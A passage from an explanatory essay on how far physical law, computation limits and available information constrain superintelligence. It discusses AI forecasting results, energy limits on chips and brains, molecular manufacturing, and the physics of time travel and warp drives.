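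(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first part depends on the forecaster. If the true probability is 70 percent, someone who says 70 percent gets an average penalty of 0.21, and someone who says 60 percent gets 0.22. A superintelligence could improve on the second forecaster only slightly.

But q depends on what the forecaster knows. An election that looks 70 percent certain to someone who has read the polls might look 90 percent certain to someone who has also read every local newspaper. So part of what looks like chance may be a lack of information, or of time to read it.

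In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) extends the argument to most practical decisions. He writes that extra computing power helps a great deal with proofs, code and chess, but much less with societies, markets or ecosystems, because reliable information about them is limited. For example, crime statistics can show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but not which person will commit one at a particular moment. He also doubts that an AI could become vastly more capable by rewriting its own software, since this would give it no new information about the world.

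This is a good argument against an AI that only thinks, but a weaker one against an AI that can order experiments, as GPT-5 did when it looked for a cheaper way to make proteins. Heylighen agrees that robots, sensors and telescopes can supply new information, but thinks this works best when people use them together, with help from AI.

### AI in forecasting contests

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

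In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

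Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that drawing level here means only that the difference in scores was not statistically significant. It also compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches and warns against concluding from them that AI is as good as the best people.

Some AI forecasters have made money as well. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That return is impressive, but many people place such bets, and newspapers mostly write about the winners. Another company, FutureSearch, had earned 6 percent on $100,000 since June.

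AI's advantage seems to come largely from doing more research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites in the first two minutes and after five minutes put the chance at 7 percent.

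In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute say they think the best superforecasters are still better than AI systems at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Someone choosing between two policies needs answers to this kind of question.

These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people. If they are right, AI scores should soon level off just above those of the best forecasters. *Telling the Future* suggests that scores could rise further, because the systems still can't read some web pages and sometimes make mistakes in reasoning about probability.

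### Better minds, or only more of them

Differences between people are a reason to doubt that human ability is close to the maximum. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Human brains all have much the same design and run on about 20 watts. If such similar brains can differ this much, a machine with a different design and far more power could probably go further. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) calls it anthropocentric to count on AI levelling off near human ability.

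Still, the best people could be close to the maximum while everyone else is far below it. The board game Go is better evidence that even the best players were well below the maximum. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Professionals have since copied many of the moves that Go programs prefer, including an early invasion of the corner that teachers used to discourage. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Go, like chess, is unusual because chance plays no part in it.

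Even if machines never think better than the best people, they can think faster, remember more and run in many copies. Chollet acknowledges most of these advantages but says people can largely get the same benefits from tools. That is partly true of memory, since people can write things down, but a notebook can't do the work of a second researcher. In Noahpinion, Smith points out that the supply of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, while companies can build more data centres whenever they can afford to.

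A million copies of an AI system, each working at ten times human speed, would do as much thinking as ten million people. UNESCO counted the equivalent of about nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. The gain would be smaller if the copies all had the same ideas or had to wait for the same laboratories.

### Patterns too complicated to explain

In the same July 2026 essay, Smith argues that machines may be able to use regularities that people can't put into words. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation, with little success. Language models then learned to converse fluently, although nobody can fully explain how they do it. Smith calls such regularities "cloud laws" and suggests that plasmas, unusual materials or economies might follow them too. AlphaFold is probably another example, since it works without giving scientists a simple rule for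 how proteins fold.

Factories may contain similar knowledge. The mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says that nobody at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. He thinks that an AI with enough cameras and sensors could learn these tricks, suggest improvements and help other companies catch up. It would still have to test each improvement on real glass, so progress here too would depend partly on how long physical tests take.

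If Smith is right, Chollet's comparison with a ball overlooks an important limit on groups of people, who can share only what they can explain to one another. But cloud laws are hard to find without a lot of data. Language models learned from trillions of words, whereas an AI learning how recessions start would have only about a dozen American examples since the Second World War.

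## What physical law forbids and how much room it leaves

An AI with unlimited data couldn't build an engine that runs without fuel. The conservation of energy rules it out, and physicists trust that law partly because it has survived a serious challenge. In beta decay, a form of radioactivity, a nucleus emits an electron, and by the late 1920s measurements had shown that some energy was missing afterwards. Niels Bohr was willing to believe that the law held only on average. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carried the missing energy away, and in 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected that particle, the neutrino.

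The mathematician Emmy Noether gave a deeper reason for the law in 1918, when she proved that total energy stays constant if the laws of physics stay the same over time. A machine that created energy would therefore need laws that changed over time. Her argument doesn't apply neatly to the universe as a whole, because space is expanding, but the effect is negligible inside a galaxy.

The second law of thermodynamics holds because violations are overwhelmingly unlikely. For example, it rules out a gas gathering by itself in one half of its container. With 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all in the left half is about 1 in 10³⁰. If the molecules took up a new arrangement a billion times a second, this would happen about once every 40 trillion years. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so nobody could build a machine that relied on this happening.

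The third limit is the speed of light, c. An object of mass m and speed v has energy

E = mc² / √(1 − v²/c²)

which grows without limit as v approaches c. At the Large Hadron Collider's design energy, protons travel less than 3 metres per second slower than light, and doubling their energy would add only about 2 metres per second. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to have beaten light by 60 billionths of a second on a 730-kilometre trip. Most of their colleagues expected a mistake, partly because faster-than-light signals would threaten the order of cause and effect, and the team soon found a badly connected cable.

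### Could later physics lift these limits?

Newton's laws once looked just as secure, and relativity and quantum theory replaced them. But the new theories had to agree with the old one wherever experiments had confirmed it. In relativity, the energy of motion is

½mv² (1 + ¾v²/c² + …)

At an airliner's speed, relativity changes the kinetic energy given by Newton's formula, ½mv², by about one part in two trillion. Any future theory will have to give the same answer, so it won't provide airliners with free energy.

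A new theory can still allow new things under conditions that nobody has tested. Quantum theory did this at the scale of atoms, where particles can tunnel through barriers that they could not cross under Newton's laws. If Carroll is right about everyday physics, the untested conditions are now extreme ones, such as the inside of a black hole. New theories can also rule things out. Newton's laws allow any speed, but relativity sets a limit at the speed of light.

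A conclusion drawn from a correct physical law can still be wrong. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had probably not shone for 100 million years, because no energy source he knew of would have lasted that long. He was right to rely on the conservation of energy, but he didn't know about nuclear energy, and the Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. Likewise, a claim that some machine could never get enough energy may be wrong if it leaves out an energy source.

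Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, argues that present knowledge already restricts what future physicists can do. He points out that relativity limits how fast a computer can send information, statistical mechanics sets the least heat it can give off when erasing information, and quantum mechanics limits how quickly it can process information. Once a computer reaches these limits, he writes, no ingenuity could make it faster. That is true only as long as those theories hold, and physicists still don't know how to combine quantum mechanics with gravity. But a better chip design alone couldn't get past the limits.

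### Heat, speed and memory

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0 either way. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are open to it, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy. At absolute temperature T, this means heat of at least

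E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat per bit erased. In 2012 a group in Lyon tested this limit by using two positions of a microscopic glass bead in a laser trap to represent a bit. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the average heat came to the limit.

Refrigerating the computer doesn't help. Each erasure gives off less heat at a lower temperature, but pumping that heat out into a warm room takes at least enough work to cancel the saving.

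Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that only operations that lose information have to give off heat, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to the rest. A NOT gate loses no information, because its input can be worked out from its output, but an AND gate does lose some, because three different pairs of inputs give 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible operations, which lose no information. Such a computer would still give off some heat when it corrected errors.

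The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where h is Planck's constant. It can therefore perform at most

4E/h

operations per second. E here is the energy the computer contains, which it need not use up. Lloyd imagines a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that puts all the energy in its mass to work, and calculates that it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

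Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. A computer of mass m, he argued, can process at most

mc²/h

bits per second, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for each kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle, but his figure is only a quarter of the one from Margolus and Levitin. It is handy for showing when brute force is hopeless. A computer as heavy as the Earth, running since the Earth formed, would have processed about 10⁹² bits. That isn't nearly enough to try the 10¹¹⁴ maps in even a simplified search for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

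Memory has a limit too. According to Jacob Bekenstein's bound, a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π. *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* (2008) recounts that Bekenstein argued for a bound of this kind from a version of the second law that includes black holes. If an object could hold more, dropping it into a black hole could lower the total entropy. For a kilogram in one litre the bound is more than 10⁴² bits, although Lloyd estimates that matter in that space could really store only about 2 × 10³¹.

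Lloyd doesn't expect anyone to build the ultimate laptop. Its memory would be a plasma at more than 500 million degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. A kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atom would be much easier to handle, and he estimates it could still do about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

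### Limits from logic, and what the DeepMind table can't predict

Some limits would remain even if energy were unlimited. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and a computer could list them, some true statements cannot be proved from them.

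Genewein and colleagues include both results in their table of limits on superintelligence, along with problems that computers can solve in principle but perhaps not quickly. They add that such limits often apply only to the worst cases. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of cities, but in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Most computer scientists believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it. Many also believed the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI claims to have disproved.

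According to the table's caption, these limits don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Physical laws restrict quantities such as energy and speed, but most goals can't be reduced to a single quantity.

The climate is a partial exception. Separating carbon dioxide from air takes at least

RT ln(1/x)

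joules per mole, where R is the gas constant and x is the fraction of the air that is carbon dioxide. This is about 0.45 billion joules a tonne. To get from about 425 parts per million back to the pre-industrial 280, someone would have to remove more than a trillion tonnes, which would take at least 5 × 10²⁰ joules. People use somewhat more than that in a year. The oceans would release carbon as the air's share fell, so the true minimum might be twice as high. Physical law therefore allows this part of the task at a surprisingly low price, although real machines need many times the minimum. There is no similar formula for ageing or for bringing back extinct species.

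### How far chips are from Landauer's limit

By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre filled with its Rubin chips can perform 7 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that such an operation must erase about ten bits, so Landauer's limit would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The data centre therefore uses roughly four million times the minimum energy per operation.

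Exponential progress would use up that headroom within a lifetime. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. At that rate, a four-million-fold improvement would take 22 doublings, or about 44 years.

Progress will probably slow before then unless engineers replace today's kind of chip. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far that kind, known as CMOS, can go. They broke down the energy of one operation roughly as

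E = N(Q + CLV²)

N is the number of transistors that switch during the operation, and Q is the heat each one releases when it switches. The other term is the energy used to charge a wire for each transistor, where C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is its length and V is the voltage.

None of these can fall very far. A transistor that held its bit with only Landauer's minimum energy would be too unreliable, so a reliable one probably needs 10 to 100 times more. Even a simple multiplication switches at least 30 transistors. The capacitance of a metre of wire barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Complicated circuits become very hard to make work below about a tenth of a volt.

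Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the ceiling on energy efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times that of NVIDIA's H100 chip, released in 2022. The true ceiling could easily be five times higher or lower. At the historical pace, a 200-fold improvement would take about 15 years.

Reversible chips could in principle do better than either limit, but *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* casts doubt on whether they could run fast enough. The paper also argues that a superintelligence made from present-day semiconductors would need far more energy than civilisation can supply, though it accepts that superintelligence is possible in principle. Energy doesn't rule out human-level intelligence, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts (Wang 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*).

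### How far the brain is from it

Nobody knows how many bits a brain erases, so estimates of how much more energy-efficient it could be differ enormously. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo calculate that Landauer's limit for a human brain is about 2.37 watts. They estimate that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, which would leave almost no room for improvement.

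But 2.37 watts is enough to erase about 8 × 10²⁰ bits a second, or nearly ten billion for each neuron, and neurons rarely fire more than a hundred times a second. Ma and Guo treat each new stretch of a neuron's changing voltage as erasing the previous one, so most of those bits probably have little to do with thinking. They call the figure a rough reference. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a measurement in blowflies that suggests far more room for improvement. Each bit of visual information took about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, more than ten million times Landauer's limit.

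Evolution might still be unable to use that headroom, because it has to work with neurons. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains that neurons send signals by opening tiny valves, called ion channels, which heat can also open by accident. An axon, the fibre that carries the signal, needs enough channels to outweigh these accidental openings. An axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres has too few and starts to fire at random. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes it only about 40 percent faster. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin thinks the thinnest axons in the human cortex are already close to the lower size limit, although for the brain as a whole he expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit. AI companies don't have to use neurons or stay within the brain's 20 watts, and a 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million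 brains.

### Forethought's estimates and the Sun

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries almost 9,000 times as much power, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would match the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 460 years and the Sun's whole output in about 1,500.

Forethought has combined this headroom with the room for better chips and software. It measures all three in effective computing power, where halving the operations software needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

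| Source of improvement | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹² times |
| Better chips of the present kind | 10² times |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 10⁶ times |
| More chips, with solar power collected on Earth | 10⁵ times |
| More chips, with the Sun's whole output | 10¹⁴ times |

The figure for more chips on Earth assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3 to 10–30 percent, and that solar power could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. If software and chips also reach their limits, the total is 10²³ on Earth and 10³² with the whole Sun.

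The software estimate is the shakiest. Forethought puts a person's lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations, and it assumed that training GPT-6, which didn't yet exist, would take 10²⁹. Matching the brain would therefore make training 100,000 times more efficient. Better lessons than people get, and better learning methods than evolution produced, might multiply that gain by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. The midpoint on a log scale, 10⁷, gives the total of 10¹² in the table.

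That calculation rests on a guess about how well anything could learn, not on a law of physics. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions. A trillion times more effective computing power may also bring far less than a trillion times more ability, since chess programs' ratings have risen slowly as computers have become faster.

### Deutsch and Bostrom on what is achievable

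The physicist David Deutsch thinks people could use nearly all of this room. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. His reason is that if people could never do something, whatever they knew, that would be a testable regularity in nature, and therefore a law forbidding it.

Deutsch applies this even to the emptiest parts of space. A cube of intergalactic space as wide as the solar system contains roughly a billion tonnes of matter, mostly hydrogen. He argues that people with the right knowledge could collect it, turn it into heavier elements and build a laboratory there.

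His argument works well against anyone who thinks a long run of failures proves something impossible. Chemists knew by 1797 that diamond is a form of carbon, but nobody could make it reliably until the 1950s, when engineers could combine high enough pressures and temperatures. The argument is weaker as a promise of what people will achieve. They might never do something because they are in the wrong place or lack enough material or time, and that would not amount to a new law of nature. The words "given the right knowledge" also leave open whether anyone could get that knowledge.

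Bostrom's more careful idea is technological maturity, which a civilisation reaches when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the most that anyone could feasibly achieve. He conjectures that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture could be true even if this took a million years, so it is compatible with most of what sceptics believe about the pace of progress.

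### The dispute over molecular machines

A long argument about molecular manufacturing shows how hard it can be to get from what physical law permits to what is achievable. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed machines far smaller than a cell that would build objects with every atom in its place by pressing reactive molecules together at exactly chosen points.

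Heat makes everything on this scale shake, but not necessarily too much. An arm of stiffness s strays from its position by about

√(kT/s)

At room temperature, thermal motion displaces the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by a root-mean-square distance of 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so a sufficiently stiff arm could still reach the right atom.

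The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, replied in 2001 that such machines couldn't work. He argued that to control a reaction, a machine would have to hold many of the surrounding atoms as well as the one it was adding, and that there isn't room for that many fingers. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were holding. Drexler answered that his designs didn't use such fingers. He pointed out that ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, already build molecules to specification.

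In *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley objected that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his machines would work without water and control reactions by holding molecules in position, and that he had never proposed to copy ribosomes.

Drexler was right that position alone can control some reactions. In 2003 researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back with mechanical force alone. But a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and placing one a second would take more than a thousand trillion years. Drexler's factories would need enormous numbers of tiny machines, and somebody would have to build the first ones by other means. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that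 nobody could reliably predict how fast or how accurate such systems would become. A superintelligence could probably simulate the reactions much better than chemists can, and might find a route they have missed, but a practical route may not exist.

### Permitted but out of reach

A goal that physical law permits can still be permanently out of reach because it requires too much material or time. No law forbids a particle accelerator that could reach the Planck energy, for example, but no civilisation is likely to have the material or time to build one.

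Limits on computation can prevent us from finding something that we could make. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins made of 100 amino acids, and one of them may be the best enzyme for breaking down a particular plastic. A laboratory might be able to make it in a week. But Bremermann's computer as heavy as the Earth couldn't test them all, so nobody will ever identify it unless there is a shortcut.

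People rarely need the best possible protein, though. Evolution has tried only a minute fraction of the possible proteins and still found enzymes that work extremely well. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature, which he did without searching through every possibility.

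## Time travel and faster-than-light travel

Physicists don't know whether a machine for visiting the past can exist, whereas protein designers know that useful proteins can. Travel to the future is possible, and astronauts who spend a long time in orbit have done a little of it, since they age slightly less than people on Earth.

A clock moving at speed v runs slower than clocks at rest by a factor of

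γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

Suppose a ship flies to a star 25 light years away and straight back at 99.5 percent of the speed of light, where the time dilation factor γ is about 10. About 50 years pass on Earth but only 5 on the ship. The Russian cosmonaut Gennady Padalka, who spent 878 days in orbit, aged about a fiftieth of a second less than he would have on the ground.

In 1957, the physicist Edwin McMillan calculated that a ship accelerating steadily at the rate of a falling stone could cover 1.2 billion light years in 21 years of the crew's time (Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron, *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes*, 2026). More than a billion years would pass on Earth. By the end, the ship's kinetic energy would be more than a billion times the energy in its own mass, so McMillan didn't expect anyone to make the trip.

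None of this helps anyone to get back. Moving clocks run slow, but at no speed below that of light do they run backwards.

### How a faster-than-light signal could reach the past

Suppose Anna, on Earth, and Ben, on a ship, both have a device that sends messages instantly.

1. Ben flies past Earth at 80 percent of the speed of light, and they both set their clocks to day 0. At this speed a moving clock runs at 60 percent of the normal rate.
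2. On day 100 Anna sends Ben a message. By her reckoning his clock reads day 60 at that moment, so he receives it on his day 60.
3. By Ben's reckoning he is at rest and Earth is moving, so it is Anna's clock that runs slow. On his day 60, hers reads day 36.
4. Ben replies at once. Since his message is instant by his reckoning, it reaches Anna on her day 36, which is 64 days before she sent hers.

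Anna and Ben disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, and in relativity neither of them is wrong. The signals needn't be instant, either. If they travel at three times the speed of light relative to whoever sends them, the reply arrives on about day 67. In general, the reply arrives too early if the signal's speed is greater than

v / (1 − √(1 − v²/c²))

which is twice the speed of light in this example. The faster the ship, the closer this threshold comes to the speed of light itself, so any signal faster than light would do if Ben's ship were fast enough.

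The argument assumes that Ben's device works exactly as Anna's does. Relativity requires this, because its laws are the same for everyone in steady motion. If signals were instant only relative to one special state of rest, no reply could arrive before its question.

*Faster-than-c signals, special relativity, and causality* examines quantum theory's prediction that light travels very slightly faster than c between two closely spaced metal plates. One pair of plates would not allow a loop like Anna and Ben's, but two pairs moving past each other at high speed might. To rule that out, the paper has to rely on an unproven conjecture by Stephen Hawking.

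### Closed timelike curves

In general relativity, a traveller might reach the past without travelling faster than light. Mass and energy bend space and time, and in some solutions of Einstein's equations the bending is so great that a traveller whose own clock always runs forward could return to the place and time they left. Physicists call such a traveller's path a closed timelike curve.

In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel published a solution to the equations of general relativity that allows time travel. It describes a universe that doesn't expand, in which all matter rotates and a closed timelike curve runs through every point. This universe needs no exotic matter, but it isn't ours, which is expanding and has no rotation that astronomers can detect.

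In 1974 Frank Tipler calculated that closed timelike curves would exist around an extremely dense, infinitely long cylinder whose surface spins at more than about half the speed of light. He suggested that a long but finite cylinder might also work. Hawking later proved a theorem that counts heavily against this suggestion. As *Topological censorship and chronology protection* (2008) describes it, creating closed timelike curves entirely within a finite region, starting from ordinary conditions, requires negative energy somewhere.

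A third design uses a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel that stays short even when its two mouths are far apart. In 1988 Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever showed how to turn one into a time machine. Suppose both mouths are on Earth in 2100, and a ship takes one of them on a fast round trip. It comes back in 2110, but only a year has passed for the travelling mouth, so a clock there shows 2101. Seen through the tunnel, the clocks at the two mouths still agree, so someone who steps into the travelling mouth in 2110 comes out of the other one in 2101.

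A time machine that can reach only dates after its construction began could not take anyone to an earlier time. The absence of tourists from the future is therefore weak evidence that time machines are impossible.

### Negative energy

A wormhole would pinch shut before anyone could cross it unless something with negative energy held it open. A throat with a radius of one metre would need a negative mass of very roughly c²/G times the radius, where G is Newton's gravitational constant. That is comparable in size to the mass of Jupiter.

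Ordinary matter satisfies the weak energy condition, which means that no observer, however they are moving, measures a negative energy density. Quantum fields can break this rule. In 1948 Hendrik Casimir predicted that two metal plates in a vacuum attract each other, and later experiments confirmed it. According to the theory, the energy density between ideal plates a distance d apart is

−π²ħc / (720d⁴)

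Between plates a thousandth of a millimetre apart, the energy density is about −0.0004 joules per cubic metre. A cubic kilometre of such gaps would contain only slightly more negative energy than the heat needed to bring a litre of water to the boil, and the plates would contain far more positive energy.

Lawrence Ford and Thomas Roman found in the 1990s that quantum theory limits negative energy even where there are no plates. For light in empty, flat space, the energy density averaged over a time of about τ can't fall below

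−3ħ / (16π²c³τ⁴)

If a burst of negative energy lasts twice as long, its maximum strength falls to a sixteenth. The limit is about −0.07 joules per cubic metre for a burst lasting a millionth of a billionth of a second, and 10⁶⁰ times smaller for one lasting a second.

In 1996 Ford and Roman applied such quantum inequalities to wormholes. They concluded that a throat with a radius of one metre would need its negative energy packed into a layer about 10⁻²¹ metres thick, a millionth of the width of a proton. They had to assume that a formula for flat space still works in small enough regions of curved space. This assumption is reasonable, but the limit might not hold if it is wrong.

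### Hawking's conjecture

In 1992 Hawking proposed that the laws of physics always prevent closed timelike curves, which would allow travel into the past, from appearing (Visser, 2002, *The quantum physics of chronology protection*).

Just before a wormhole becomes a time machine, light can enter one mouth, leave by the other and cross the gap between them to arrive back almost exactly when it set out. In quantum theory even a vacuum has small fluctuations, and *Closed timelike curves in PT-symmetric wormholes* (2025) describes how these could follow the same path repeatedly, gaining energy on each pass, like feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. Hawking thought that the growing energy would bend spacetime enough to stop the wormhole from becoming a time machine.

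But this feedback doesn't always occur. *Particle Creation Near the Chronology Horizon* cites examples indicating that the effect alone can't prove the chronology protection conjecture. According to *Can the Universe Create Itself?*, Hawking admitted this.

*Quantum Field Theory on Spacetimes with a Compactly Generated Cauchy Horizon* (Kay, Radzikowski and Wald, 1996) proves that the usual quantum theory of a simple field breaks down at certain points on a time machine's chronology horizon, the boundary beyond which closed timelike curves exist. The proof applies to a time machine that someone builds in a finite region. Physicists calculate a field's energy by comparing its values at neighbouring points, and at these points on the horizon the comparison gives no meaningful answer.

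The three of them see this as support for Hawking. But *Time travelling in emergent spacetime* (2019) argues that it could equally mean that physicists are using the wrong theory. Their calculations treat matter with quantum mechanics but gravity with Einstein's equations, and this combination may fail at the horizon. Physicists can't decide between the two interpretations without a quantum theory of gravity, which they don't have.

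Results from 2026 haven't settled whether time travel is possible. *Closed Timelike Curves from a Vacuum Traveling Wave* (2026) presents an exact solution of Einstein's equations in which closed timelike curves form from smooth, ordinary-looking conditions without negative energy. Hawking's theorem doesn't apply to this solution because its horizon doesn't arise entirely within a finite region. That also makes the solution a poor design for a time machine, but it shows that Einstein's equations and the absence of negative energy aren't enough to rule out time travel.

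*A no-go theorem for closed timelike curves in globally null-foliated spacetimes* (2026) gives a three-line proof that rules out closed timelike curves in a large family of spacetimes. In these spacetimes, a certain quantity increases along every path a traveller could take, so no traveller can return to the place and time they started from.

*Optical time travel* (2026) proposes a laboratory test in which a pulse of light leaves a device before it enters. The experimenters would have to launch a matching partner pulse beforehand, so nothing would travel into the past. They would check whether the device amplifies vacuum noise, as Hawking's argument suggests, but the result couldn't show how gravity behaves.

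### Killing one's grandfather

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that logic alone doesn't rule out visits to the past. A common objection is that a visitor could kill their own grandfather before he had children. Lewis imagines a time traveler, Tim, who tries to do this with a rifle, a clear shot and years of practice. Tim can kill his grandfather in the sense that he has everything the job normally takes, but he can't in the sense that his grandfather did in fact survive. Lewis compares this with his own ability to speak Finnish, since he has the larynx and brain for it but never learned the language.

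So Tim will fail for some ordinary reason, such as a jammed rifle or a change of heart. I think this defeats the logical objection. But if thousands of people made the same attempt, they would all have to fail, and their failures would look oddly coordinated.

The physicist Igor Novikov turned the same idea into the principle that only events consistent with the whole loop can happen. In 1991 Thorne and two colleagues tested this on a billiard ball that enters a wormhole, comes out earlier and heads for its younger self. If the older ball knocked the younger one away from the wormhole, it would never have gone in. But they found consistent paths in which the older ball strikes only a glancing blow, which sends the younger ball into the wormhole on the path that leads to that same blow. They found infinitely many consistent paths for the same starting conditions, so the laws of motion no longer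 determined what the ball would do.

In the same year, David Deutsch offered a quantum solution. Imagine a bit that goes back in time and meets a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. No single value is consistent, since the bit would have to equal its own opposite. But if the bit is 1 with probability p, consistency requires only that

p = 1 − p

so p is 1/2. Deutsch proved that quantum mechanics always allows some consistent mixture of this kind. He interprets it in terms of parallel universes, so that a traveller who kills a grandfather does so in a universe where the traveller was never born.

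A loop like this would also make computers far more powerful. A program could receive a guess from the future, check it, and send back the same guess if it is right or the next one if it is wrong. If a right answer exists, the only consistent history is one in which the guess was right from the start. Scott Aaronson and John Watrous showed in 2009 that computers with access to Deutsch's loops could solve problems that scientists believe take ordinary computers impossibly long. Some researchers see this as another reason to doubt that such loops exist.

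Experimenters have simulated closed timelike curves with photons since at least 2014, and *Closed Timelike Curve Decoding on Quantum Hardware* (2026) continues this work. In these experiments one particle represents an older version of another, but nothing travels through time.

### Alcubierre's warp drive

In 1994 Miguel Alcubierre found a way to describe a faster-than-light ship in general relativity. The ship sits in a bubble of flat space, while space contracts ahead of the bubble and expands behind it. With c set to 1, he wrote the geometry as

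ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

Here v is the speed of the bubble, and f falls from 1 inside it to 0 far away. Passengers inside feel no acceleration, and their clocks run at the same rate as clocks at home. Lobo and Crawford explain in *Weak energy condition violation and superluminal travel* that nothing overtakes light locally, since a light beam inside the bubble still outruns the ship.

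Einstein's equations then determine how much energy the bubble's wall must contain. For observers carried along with the geometry, the energy density is proportional to −v² times the square of the wall's steepness. Neither square can be negative, so the energy density is never positive, even if the bubble moves much slower than light.

Adding this up over a bubble of radius R with a wall of thickness Δ gives a total negative mass of about

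v²R² / (12GΔ)

At the speed of light, a warp bubble with a radius of 100 metres and a wall one metre thick needs about half the mass of the Sun. But in 1997 Michael Pfenning and Lawrence Ford showed that the quantum inequalities limit the wall's thickness to roughly a hundred times the Planck length, about 10⁻³³ metres. This raises the total to around 10⁶³ kilograms, about ten billion times the mass of all the ordinary matter in the visible universe. In 1999 Chris Van Den Broeck reduced the figure to a few solar masses with a bubble that is microscopic outside and large inside, though its walls are still extremely thin.

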